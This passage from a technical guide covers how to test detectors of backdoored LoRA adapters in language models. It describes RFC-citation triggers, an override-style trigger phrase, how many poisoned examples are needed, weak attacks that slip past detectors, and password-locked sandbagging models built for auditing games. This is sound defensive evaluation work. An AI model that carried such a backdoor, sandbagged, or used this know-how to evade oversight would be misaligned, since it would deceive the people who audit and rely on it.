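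Lelle scored the same 34 adapters with three lists of probes. For each list, the threshold was the highest score among the four clean adapters.

| Probe list | Probes | AUROC, gap | AUROC, mean | Caught by gap | Caught by mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Includes the real trigger | 21 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Real trigger removed | 20 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| All RFC citations removed | 15 | 0.908 | 0.925 | 25 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

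The list with the real trigger is a positive control, a test that should succeed if everything works. If the detector had failed even with this list, either the backdoor or the software would have been faulty. It succeeded, so the misses in the bottom row must come from the choice of probes. But a positive control doesn't measure how well the detector would work in practice, because a defender doesn't know the trigger.

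The middle row isn't a fair test, though it looks like one, because the list still contained five other RFC citations and the model had learned to respond to RFC citations in general. After training with 50 poisoned examples, unfamiliar RFC citations worked on 96% of hostile prompts, compared with 17% for similar citations of other standards. A defender who hadn't heard of the attack would have included RFC citations only by luck.

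Even the shortest list benefited from resembling the attack, because citations of other standards provided most of the signal for the strongest backdoors. Lelle then trained three adapters with a different trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", which worked on 67% to 90% of hostile prompts. With probes similar to this trigger, the gap was at least 0.62 for every adapter. Without them, the gaps were 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031, compared with 0.029 for a clean adapter, so the gap no longer detected anything. The mean still exceeded its threshold for two of the three adapters.

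A designer may not know which probes resemble the trigger. When Lelle planted the RFC backdoor in a Llama model, two of the three adapters learned to respond to "per" at the start of the prompt instead of to "RFC". Lelle had included the nonsense phrase "perfunctory effervescent loquacity" as a probe that should do nothing. It triggered the backdoor on 85% to 90% of hostile prompts, apparently because the model splits "perfunctory" into pieces that begin with "per".

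Lelle removed, in stages, everything written with the attack in mind, which is a good check for any detector. The organisation's engineers could remove probes, features or synthetic training attacks that resemble a test attack and measure how far detection falls. If it falls sharply, the original result depended on knowing the attack.

### The same effect in image detection

Image researchers have studied this kind of match between detector and attack most systematically, using detectors trained on normal images and altered copies of them. The earlier flipped-image example showed how much a good match helps.

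Yoo and colleagues also found that training with artificial anomalies that poorly match the test anomalies can be worse than training with none. In one experiment, the test anomalies were images with a patch cut out. They trained a detector with each of 13 alterations and compared it with the same type of detector trained on unaltered images. The three alterations that cut out or pasted in patches improved detection. Nine of the other ten, including rotation and colour changes, made it significantly worse.

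A higher average score can hide worse detection of some anomalies. With aeroplanes as the normal class, training on rotated aeroplanes raised a detector's average AUROC over nine kinds of anomaly. Detection improved for birds, frogs and deer but worsened for cars and lorries, which had been easier for the ordinary detector to detect.

The problem Yoo and colleagues describe with training anomalies also affects validation. If engineers train a detector on transplanted layers and validate it on more transplanted layers, they measure its performance when the test attacks match the training anomalies as closely as possible. They should validate each candidate on alterations that weren't used to train it, and compare it with a version trained without artificial attacks.

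Choosing the alteration automatically doesn't fully solve the problem. *DSV* (Yoo et al.) proposes a label-free measure of how well the training alteration matches the anomalies in the test data. On 21 tasks, the measure chose better detectors than a wide range of other methods did. *Self-Tuning Self-Supervised Image Anomaly Detection* (2023) also needs no labels, but its validation data contain unlabelled anomalies as well as normal images. Both methods therefore rely on anomalies, which an organisation with only benign adapters doesn't have.

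### Traces of one script

Matched clean controls guard against a detector that merely recognises the engineers' script. But attacks from one script may share features that the controls lack, such as filler text or a planted response.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows how strong such traces can be. The study covers 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned to have one unusual property, such as treating false claims about baking cakes as true. The team ran each model and its base model on 10,000 samples of unrelated text and averaged the difference in the two models' internal activity over the first five tokens (words or pieces of words). When the team added this difference to the model's activity as it wrote, the model produced text similar to its fine-tuning data. For instance, a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice recommended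 high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

A language model given these traces was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose of the fine-tuning as one that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

Most of these models had no backdoor, so the traces come from narrow training in general. A detector could use them to pick out test models trained mostly on data about one thing, but it might then miss an attacker who hides a few poisoned examples in a large, varied dataset. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the traces, though some models then learned the intended property less well.

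One symptom is that the detector scores the team's own benign adapters higher than benign adapters from elsewhere. Sham controls can show that the detector responds to the inserted examples, but they come from the same script as the attacks. The engineers should therefore also ask a colleague to write a second script from a short description of the backdoor, without seeing the first. If detection is much worse on the colleague's adapters, the detector was probably relying on traces of the original script.

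### Attacks at a convenient strength

Designers tend to choose settings at which the backdoor works reliably, and those settings often also make it easy to detect. In Abad and colleagues' review of backdoor defences, the most common shares of poisoned data were 1% and 5%. Most papers tested one to five attacks, and none of the five most popular attacks was newer than 2021.

Lelle varied the number of poisoned examples in small steps instead. The table shows the average success of the RFC trigger over three training runs of a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

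| Poisoned examples | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 15 | 31% |
| 17 | 39% |
| 19 | 56% |
| 20 | 73% |
| 22 | 69% |
| 24 | 94% |

All the adapters that Lelle's detector missed with the shortest probe list had between 15 and 19 poisoned examples. If Lelle had tested only adapters with 20 or more, the detector would have caught all of them even without RFC probes, and the test would not have revealed the weakness.

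The same number of poisoned examples can also produce backdoors that work at very different rates. With 25 examples, the trigger always worked in a rank-16 adapter for this model but only 53% of the time in a rank-8 adapter. In the Llama model, it worked about 30% of the time in one training run and about 90% in another. A larger model with 7 billion parameters needed far fewer examples. In one run with five examples, the trigger worked 58% of the time.

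A wide gap between the benign and malicious scores suggests that the attacks are too strong to test the detector. The calibration scores from Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues show such a gap for all three model families. The engineers should weaken the attack until the detector begins to miss it, and report the attack success rate at that point. A detector that fails only when the trigger works less than 5% of the time is much more useful than one that already fails when the trigger works 50% of the time, even if both detect the full-strength attack perfectly.

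### Adjusting until the known attacks are caught

When a detector misses a test attack, engineers naturally revise it and test it again. After enough rounds, it will catch every attack in the set, partly by chance. Suppose the engineers have ten test attacks, and every revision they try would catch 80% of attacks in general. Each revision has an 11% chance of catching all ten (0.8¹⁰). If the revisions' results are independent, the engineers will get a perfect score after about nine attempts on average, even though the detector still catches only 80% of attacks in general.

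*Evaluating Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (2025) compares 13 algorithms, with more than 80 settings between them, on nearly 500 datasets. Changing the settings often affected performance more than changing the algorithm. A designer who tunes a new detector carefully but runs its rivals with default settings can therefore make the new detector score higher for reasons unrelated to its new idea.

A detector's performance can drop when the conditions change, as it did for Lelle's weight statistics. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the best of 19 statistics perfectly separated 4 clean adapters from 30 poisoned ones. This was very unlikely to be luck, since the chance that any of 19 statistics unrelated to poisoning would do as well is below one in a thousand if the adapters are independent. But on the 7-billion-parameter model, the same statistic had an AUROC of 0.645, and none of the 19 exceeded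 0.70.

On the Llama model, four other statistics perfectly separated three clean adapters from three poisoned ones, but this is much weaker evidence. A statistic unrelated to poisoning would perfectly separate two groups of three, in one direction or the other, one time in ten, so about two out of 19 such statistics would do so on average.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' results improved from 97% to 100% as they went from five features to 20. Keeping the four matrices separate is sensible and may well help against other attacks. But if errors in the first test guided the revision, the second test partly measures how well the team corrected them.

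A long history of revisions that each fixed one missed attack is a warning sign, especially if the fixes are special rules. The engineers should log each revision and the attack that prompted it. Once they stop changing the detector, they should have new attacks written and score them once. If they revise the detector again because it missed some of these, they will need another new set.

### Dropping the attacks that the detector misses

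A designer can also improve the score by removing attacks from the test. This is often justified, because some attacks don't work and others would never occur in practice. But the designer may look harder for a reason to remove an attack when the detector has missed it.

The first version of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' paper illustrates how a designer's choice of attacks could mislead. One reason it gives for using rank 16 throughout is that at rank 32 a backdoor may blend in with ordinary fine-tuning and "evade detection". But the attacker chooses the rank, so an expected failure at rank 32 is a reason to test it. The revised version compares ranks and reports a modest effect. Its measure of how well benign and backdoored cases separate was 0.61 at rank 8, 0.79 at rank 16 and 0.75 at rank 32.

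A designer's judgement about which attacks are realistic can also favour the detector. Abad and colleagues tried three detectors on image classifiers they had backdoored with several attacks. The detectors caught successful BadNets and AdvDoor attacks but missed successful Narcissus attacks. Narcissus is a clean-label attack, meaning its poisoned training images keep their correct labels. Abad and colleagues consider clean-label attacks more realistic than the usual kind, because an attacker may not control the labels, but a designer might leave Narcissus out as too exotic.

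The clearest sign of biased exclusions is that the detector missed nearly all the excluded attacks. Suppose a team writes 40 attacks and its detector catches 30. The team then excludes six attacks as unrealistic, all of which the detector missed. The reported detection rate rises from 75% to 88%. If the exclusions were unrelated to the misses, the chance that all six would be misses is about 1 in 18,000.

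To avoid this, the engineers can let someone who hasn't seen the scores decide which attacks are realistic. They should also list every attack they built, give the reason for any exclusion, and report the detection rate with and without the excluded attacks. Lelle's paper is a good model because it reports the second trigger in full, even though one of the detector's two statistics failed on it.

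### What designer-written attacks are good for

The organisation's engineers should still write their own attacks. They can train a few poisoned adapters quickly, without waiting for outside help, and they know exactly what each one contains. That makes it much easier to find out why the detector missed one.

Failing such a test is far more informative than passing it. Suppose a third of candidate detectors are good in general, a third are narrow (they catch only attacks like the designer's) and a third are broken. The good ones pass the designer's test 95% of the time, the narrow ones 90% and the broken ones 5%. The table shows how likely a candidate is to be each kind after it passes or fails.

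| | Good | Narrow | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After a pass | 50% | 47% | 3% |
| After a failure | 5% | 9% | 86% |

A detector that catches the attacks its designer wrote is almost certainly not broken, but passing this test hardly helps to show whether it is good or catches only a narrow range of attacks. If it fails, the engineers can reject it or look for the fault.

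Lelle found a serious fault in STRIP this way, using only six adapters. STRIP, a well-known method from image classification, mixes other content into an input and measures how much the model's answers vary. It relies on a trigger fixing the answer, so it treats unusually steady answers as a sign of a backdoor. In Lelle's test, the three clean adapters all gave steadier answers than the three poisoned ones, so STRIP's AUROC was 0. An engineer who had installed STRIP without trying it on even one home-made backdoor would have rejected the clean adapters first.

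## Tests built by other people and what a result entitles one to say

Letting other people build the test can expose a detector to attacks its designers did not think of. The strictest version is a sealed test, in which someone else runs the detector on models that the detector's designers cannot inspect.

### How TrojAI sealed its tests

In TrojAI, research teams built detectors, and an evaluation team built the models and scored the detectors. Each round used new models. The February 2021 round, on image classifiers, had 1,007 training models, 288 test models and 288 holdout models.

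The research teams received the training models with their labels, but never the test models. They submitted each detector as a container, a single file that holds a program and all the software it needs. NIST ran the container on the test models and published the detector's score on a leaderboard.

The teams had to submit finished programs, although sending them the test models would have been simpler. Reese and colleagues point out that researchers who had the models could have intervened by hand, perhaps even solving some cases themselves. These researchers could also have learned about the hidden behaviour by studying the models' inputs and outputs.

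A program could still be written to send out information about the test models, so NIST ran each container in a virtual machine with no network connection. Under the rules in its *Submission*, NIST also suppressed log messages during official runs because they could have leaked test data.

A team can also learn from the published score by changing its detector and keeping the change if the score rises. Reese and colleagues call this "a sort of manual gradient ascent". TrojAI slowed it by limiting each team to roughly one submission every 12 hours.

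Suppose a team submits 60 versions of a detector in a month, and each would classify 80% of all such models correctly. A single score on 288 models has a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points. If the versions' results are independent, the best of the 60 will score about 85% on average, and the best of five would score about 83%. Versions of one detector tend to make the same mistakes, so the best score will actually exceed 80% by less than this.

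The Trojan Detection Challenge, a separate competition, had a stricter limit. According to its notice *Test phase has started*, the organisers allowed each team five submissions in total and kept the scores private during the week of testing. A team could still benefit from having its best submission count, but it couldn't use the scores to improve the next one.

The holdout models show whether repeated submissions have inflated the test scores. NIST also withheld these models, and at first ran only the best detectors on them. NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) reports an early example, in which the pass mark was a cross-entropy below 0.3465. Cross-entropy is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the detector gave to the correct answer, so lower is better. A detector that always answers 50% scores 0.693, twice the pass mark.

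Five submissions from four teams had passed on the test models. On the holdout models, three passed again, with scores between 0.22 and 0.28, and two failed, with scores of 0.40 and 0.41. NIST concluded that the participants had not collectively overfitted to the test models. The margins of error were about 0.1, so the two failures may have been due to chance.

Outsiders can't check the labels in a sealed test while it is running, so the people who run it have to look for errors themselves, such as the mislabelled models in TrojAI's first round. NIST released the test and holdout models after that round, which let others examine them.

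### Overfitting to the models and to the round

Reese and colleagues later measured how much the detectors had adapted to the models their developers could see. They ran submissions from the February 2021 round on that round's training, test and holdout models.

The detectors often did better on the training models than on the test and holdout models. One team, Perspecta-PurdueRutgers, made three submissions in a row that did very well on the training models and poorly on the other two sets. Its next submission did worse on the training models but improved enough on the others to pass the round. Engineers choosing by training results would have kept one of the earlier submissions.

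The teams did not do clearly better on the test models than on the holdout models, so they probably had not learned much about the test models from their scores. This is reassuring about TrojAI's procedure, but a leaderboard without a submission limit might not be as safe.

The evaluation team also tested detectors from each of three image rounds on the other rounds' models, and detectors that did well on their own round often did poorly on the others. For example, the ARM-UCSD team's detectors for the third round worked well on that round's models but poorly on those of the second and fourth. According to TrojAI's *Round 3 is Now Live!* (2020), the third round's models differed from the second round's only in added adversarial training, so a change in training was enough to make a good detector do poorly.

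Some later entries worked on models from more rounds. Perspecta-PurdueRutgers' second-round detectors did poorly on fourth-round models, but some of its fourth-round detectors did well on second-round models and fairly well on third-round ones. Reese and colleagues count this as a success for the programme.

However, these detectors worked on earlier rounds, whose training models the teams had already seen. An organisation needs a detector that works on later attacks. None of the third-round entries that Reese and colleagues describe did well on the fourth round.

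The TrojAI programme warns in its list of lessons that detectors can easily overfit to their training data "or even to specific round characteristics". Many detectors were robust to changes in architecture and source data but extremely sensitive to the learning rate, the length of training, the models' accuracy and the type of trigger. Teams had put much of their effort into tuning detectors for each round. TrojAI responded by releasing fewer training models, sometimes only one clean and one poisoned model.

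Combining several detectors raised scores on the test models, but did so less consistently on the holdout models. An ensemble therefore needs its own final test, even if each detector in it has already had one.

### One method across many rounds

In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) used the same method on every round without tailoring it. Their detector treats every weight in a model as a feature, keeps the 1,000 weights that individually best separate poisoned from clean training models, and fits a logistic regression to them. It needs labelled poisoned models, so it isn't a novelty detector, but its results show how much a sealed score can depend on the round.

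| Round | Task | AUROC, linear classifier | AUROC, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image classification | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The classifier averaged 0.96 on the sealed tests from the other five rounds but was close to chance on the sealed test from round 13, where the test models had different triggers and came from a different distribution than the training models.

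Round 9, on language models, exposed a different weakness. Its 210 training models covered nine combinations of task and architecture, and each combination needed its own classifier. That left about 23 training models per classifier, and many of the classifiers did poorly. After the organisers released the test models, Huster and colleagues added them to the training data and scored the classifiers on the holdout models. Every classifier then had an AUROC of at least 0.6, and the average was 0.77. Too little training data was therefore part of the problem, but the round was also hard.

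A new trigger does not always defeat the method. In a smaller experiment with images of clothing, Huster and colleagues trained the classifier on models with one of two triggers and tested it on models with the other. The AUROC was between 0.83 and 1.00 when they first sorted the weights in each part of the network by size. Someone who had run only this experiment would have expected the method to do better in round 13 than it did.

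NIST's *Results* page likewise states that its leaderboard scores apply only to the dataset tested and "do not indicate general purpose trojan detection algorithm quality".

### A colleague who writes the attacks

A small team can get much of the benefit of a sealed test by asking a colleague to write attacks without seeing the detector. The engineers describe the threat, list the base models that staff use and set a training budget, but don't mention the detector's features. The colleague chooses the triggers and hidden behaviours, checks that the backdoors work and trains matched clean controls. The engineers then receive the adapters under random names and score them once, while a third person keeps the labels.

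Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe a more elaborate version in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. They studied sandbagging, where a model hides what it can do during an evaluation. A red team of three or four people trained five models. A blue team of the same size had to decide which were sandbagging, without knowing how the red team had trained them. A referee enforced the rules and judged the answers.

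Several of the rules would suit the organisation. To ensure that there was sandbagging to detect, a sandbagging model had to do at least 10 percentage points better on some task when given a password, and the difference had to be statistically significant. The red team could give benign models odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages, to see whether the blue team raised false alarms.

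Before the real game, the teams played a trial with simple models to test the handover and look for gaps in the barriers between teams. The organisation should do the same with a few adapters, because file sizes, dates or leftover notes could reveal which ones are poisoned.

The blue team had a limited number of working hours. At first it classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and flagging all three benign models. When it was allowed to train the models, it classified two correctly. Some other methods looked promising after the game, but by then the blue team knew the answers. Taylor and colleagues warn that success under those conditions is not strong evidence that the team could have won.

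They also say that ten models and one blue team are too few to estimate a detection rate. If the organisation's detector catches five out of five poisoned adapters, the 95% lower bound on its detection rate for such attacks is 55%.

A colleague may have read the same papers as the engineers and thought of the same attacks, so two colleagues who work separately are more useful than one who trains twice as many adapters.

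### Public collections of models

The organisation can also use models made by other researchers. *PEFTGuard* (2024) introduced PADBench, a public set of benign and backdoored adapters. *Z-PEFT* (2026) describes it as 13,300 LoRA adapters covering several base models, tasks and attack methods, and uses it to compare three detectors. PADBench is a more independent test of the *Z-PEFT* detector than of the *PEFTGuard* detector, whose designers also chose the attacks in PADBench.

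PADBench contains only the query and value weights, which belong to the attention mechanism, so it can't test a detector that looks for backdoors in the feed-forward part of a model.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 language models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret geopolitical loyalties and opposition to AI regulation. Asking the models about the behaviour doesn't reveal it. The collection is useful if the organisation wants to detect hidden behaviour in general, but a miss on one of these models may be only weak evidence about how well a detector finds backdoors with a specific trigger.

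Models borrowed from someone else's test need to be checked for the behaviour they are supposed to have before a detector is scored on them. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a check of 13 AuditBench models against criteria fixed in advance. To pass, a model had to show its stated behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to elicit it, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference between its rate and an ordinary model's had to lie entirely above 20 percentage points. Only seven passed. If a detector missed the other six, that might be because they showed little of the behaviour it was meant to detect.

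NIST similarly warns that some of the models left over from TrojAI may be poorly trained. The engineers should read the information supplied with each model and repeat the main measurements themselves.

They should also score the collection's benign models at the threshold they intend to use, in case the detector is reacting to how the collection's makers train adapters in general.

Anyone can study a public collection while designing a detector, so it isn't sealed. The organisation should decide at the start which collections its engineers may use for choosing a detector, and set at least one aside unopened for the final test.

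### A plan written before scoring

Engineers who test on other people's attacks can still adjust the analysis after seeing the scores. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) propose writing the analysis plan in two parts in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*. The first part, completed before training, covers the question, the data, the measure of success and the methods for comparison. The second, completed before testing, records the final model and its settings, any changes to the plan, and whether anyone has already had access to the test data.

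They illustrate the need with predictions of how often people will share a post on social media. A model can be almost 100% accurate at predicting whether a post will be shared at least ten times, because very few posts are. A model that predicts the number of shares explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both could publish only the first result. Similarly, an engineer who tries several definitions of a working backdoor could report only the one that gives the best result.

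Hofman and colleagues tried their template with six doctoral students, who used survey answers to predict depression in teenagers. Several needed reminders to commit to a specific choice. Asked what they would do if the test result was disappointing, half said they would go back to the test data in ways that could bias the result unless fully reported, even though they had just been through a procedure designed to prevent this. Six students are too few to show how common this is.

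The first part of the organisation's plan should state the target false positive rate, what counts as a working backdoor, and the rule for choosing between candidate detectors. The second should specify the exact version of the detector and its threshold, the valid reasons for excluding an attack, and the result that would justify installing the detector. Someone outside the team should keep a dated copy. The engineers can still change the plan, but readers will be able to see that they did.

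### Attackers who know the detector

A test built by a colleague who hasn't seen the detector, or a sealed test whose models were fixed before any detector arrived, doesn't measure how the detector would do against an attacker who knows how it works. Such an attacker can look for the attacks it handles worst. Abad and colleagues found that researchers almost never test backdoor defences against attackers who know about the defence.

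The attacker's choices matter, since detectors' accuracy on backdoored models depended heavily on training intensity in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*.

If the organisation wants to know how its detector would fare, it should give the detector to an independent team and ask them to defeat it. It should report the result separately, with the time and access the team had, and restrict who can see the details. If it hasn't run such a test, it should say so in its results statement.

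### What each kind of evidence permits

The table shows what an organisation can claim after each kind of test, assuming it used enough cases and scored the final ones only once.

| Evidence | Claim it permits | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out benign adapters only | The false positive rate for benign adapters from similar sources | Whether the detector catches any attacks |
| Synthetic attacks made by altering benign adapters | Which candidate is best at finding these alterations | The detection rate for working backdoors |
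| New poisoned adapters from families used in the choice | The detection rate for more attacks of the same kinds | Performance on other families |
| Nested tests that leave out one family at a time | How well this way of choosing a detector carries over to other families by the same designers | Performance on attacks the designers didn't think of |
| A colleague's attacks, written without seeing the detector | The detection rate for each of the colleague's families | Whether other people would write different attacks |
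| A public collection that the engineers had not used | The detection rate for the verified attacks in that collection | Performance on attacks made in other ways |
| A sealed test on familiar families | A detection rate that doesn't depend on inspecting the test models | Performance on new families |
| A sealed test on new families | The detection rate for each of those new families | Performance on later families and against attackers who know the detector |

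The rows are only roughly ordered by strength of evidence. Fifty adapters from a colleague can be better evidence than five in a sealed test. Evidence about detection also can't replace evidence about false alarms, so even a sealed test on new families needs plenty of benign adapters from the sources that staff use.

A good results statement names the version, the cases and the gaps. Suppose the organisation's detector flagged 4 of 500 further benign adapters. A colleague then wrote three families of attack with 50 working backdoors each, and the detector caught 45, 38 and 12 of them. The organisation could write:

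> Version 3.1 screens rank-16 adapters for our two approved base models. We set its threshold on 400 trusted adapters, aiming for a false positive rate of 1%. It flagged 4 of 500 benign adapters from other authors (0.8%; 95% interval 0.2% to 2.0%). A colleague who had not seen the detector wrote three families of backdoor, with 50 working examples of each. At the same threshold, the detector caught 90% of the backdoors triggered by a fixed phrase (78% to 97%), 76% of those triggered by a topic (62% to 87%) and 24% of those triggered by a writing style (13% to 38%). We scored these adapters once and excluded none. The intervals treat the adapters as independent. We have not tested other base models or ranks, other families of backdoor, or attackers who know how the detector works. Staff should not treat a pass as proof that an adapter is safe.

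The statement leaves out the average over the three families, 63%, because it would hide the poor result for writing styles.

The warning about passes matters because a pass may barely change the odds that an adapter has a backdoor. If one adapter in 1,000 has a backdoor triggered by a writing style, about one in 1,300 of those that pass will have one.

### Records that turn later cases into test data

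Once the detector is in use, the organisation may meet the real attacks it lacked at the start. They can serve as test data only if it has kept enough information about them. For every adapter it screens, it should record:

- a copy of the adapter, with its author, source, base model, rank and date of arrival;
- the version of the detector, its settings and threshold, and the adapter's score;
- the decision, and the findings of any investigation;
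- how any problem first came to light.

The rules for TrojAI's containers are a useful model for the second item. With each submission, NIST required entrants to state the exact version of their code, the settings they had tuned and what had changed since their previous submission.

Recording how each problem came to light is important because the detector affects which cases the organisation finds. Suppose the organisation confirms 12 malicious adapters. It found seven only because the detector flagged them, and five because of outside warnings. The detector had also flagged three of those five, which gives a detection rate of 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 15% to 95%. This is a fairer estimate than the 83% obtained by counting all 12 adapters, ten of which the detector flagged, because that count leaves out any attacks that the detector missed and nobody reported.

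Investigating a random sample of the adapters that passed could also reveal misses, but if only one in several thousand is malicious, even a large sample will probably contain none. The organisation will therefore depend mainly on warnings and on cases that other organisations share.

A confirmed attack can test only the versions of a detector that existed before the engineers studied the attack. The organisation should therefore score each new case with the installed version and any reserve candidates before showing it to the engineers. After that, the case belongs in the selection set, along with any similar adapters from the same attacker.

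Harmless adapters that the detector flagged need similar care. The engineers can learn from them, but adding only these to the calibration set would give it too many high scores, which would raise the threshold and cause the detector to miss more attacks. To keep the calibration set up to date, the organisation should instead add a random sample of all the adapters that staff submit, after checking that they are benign.
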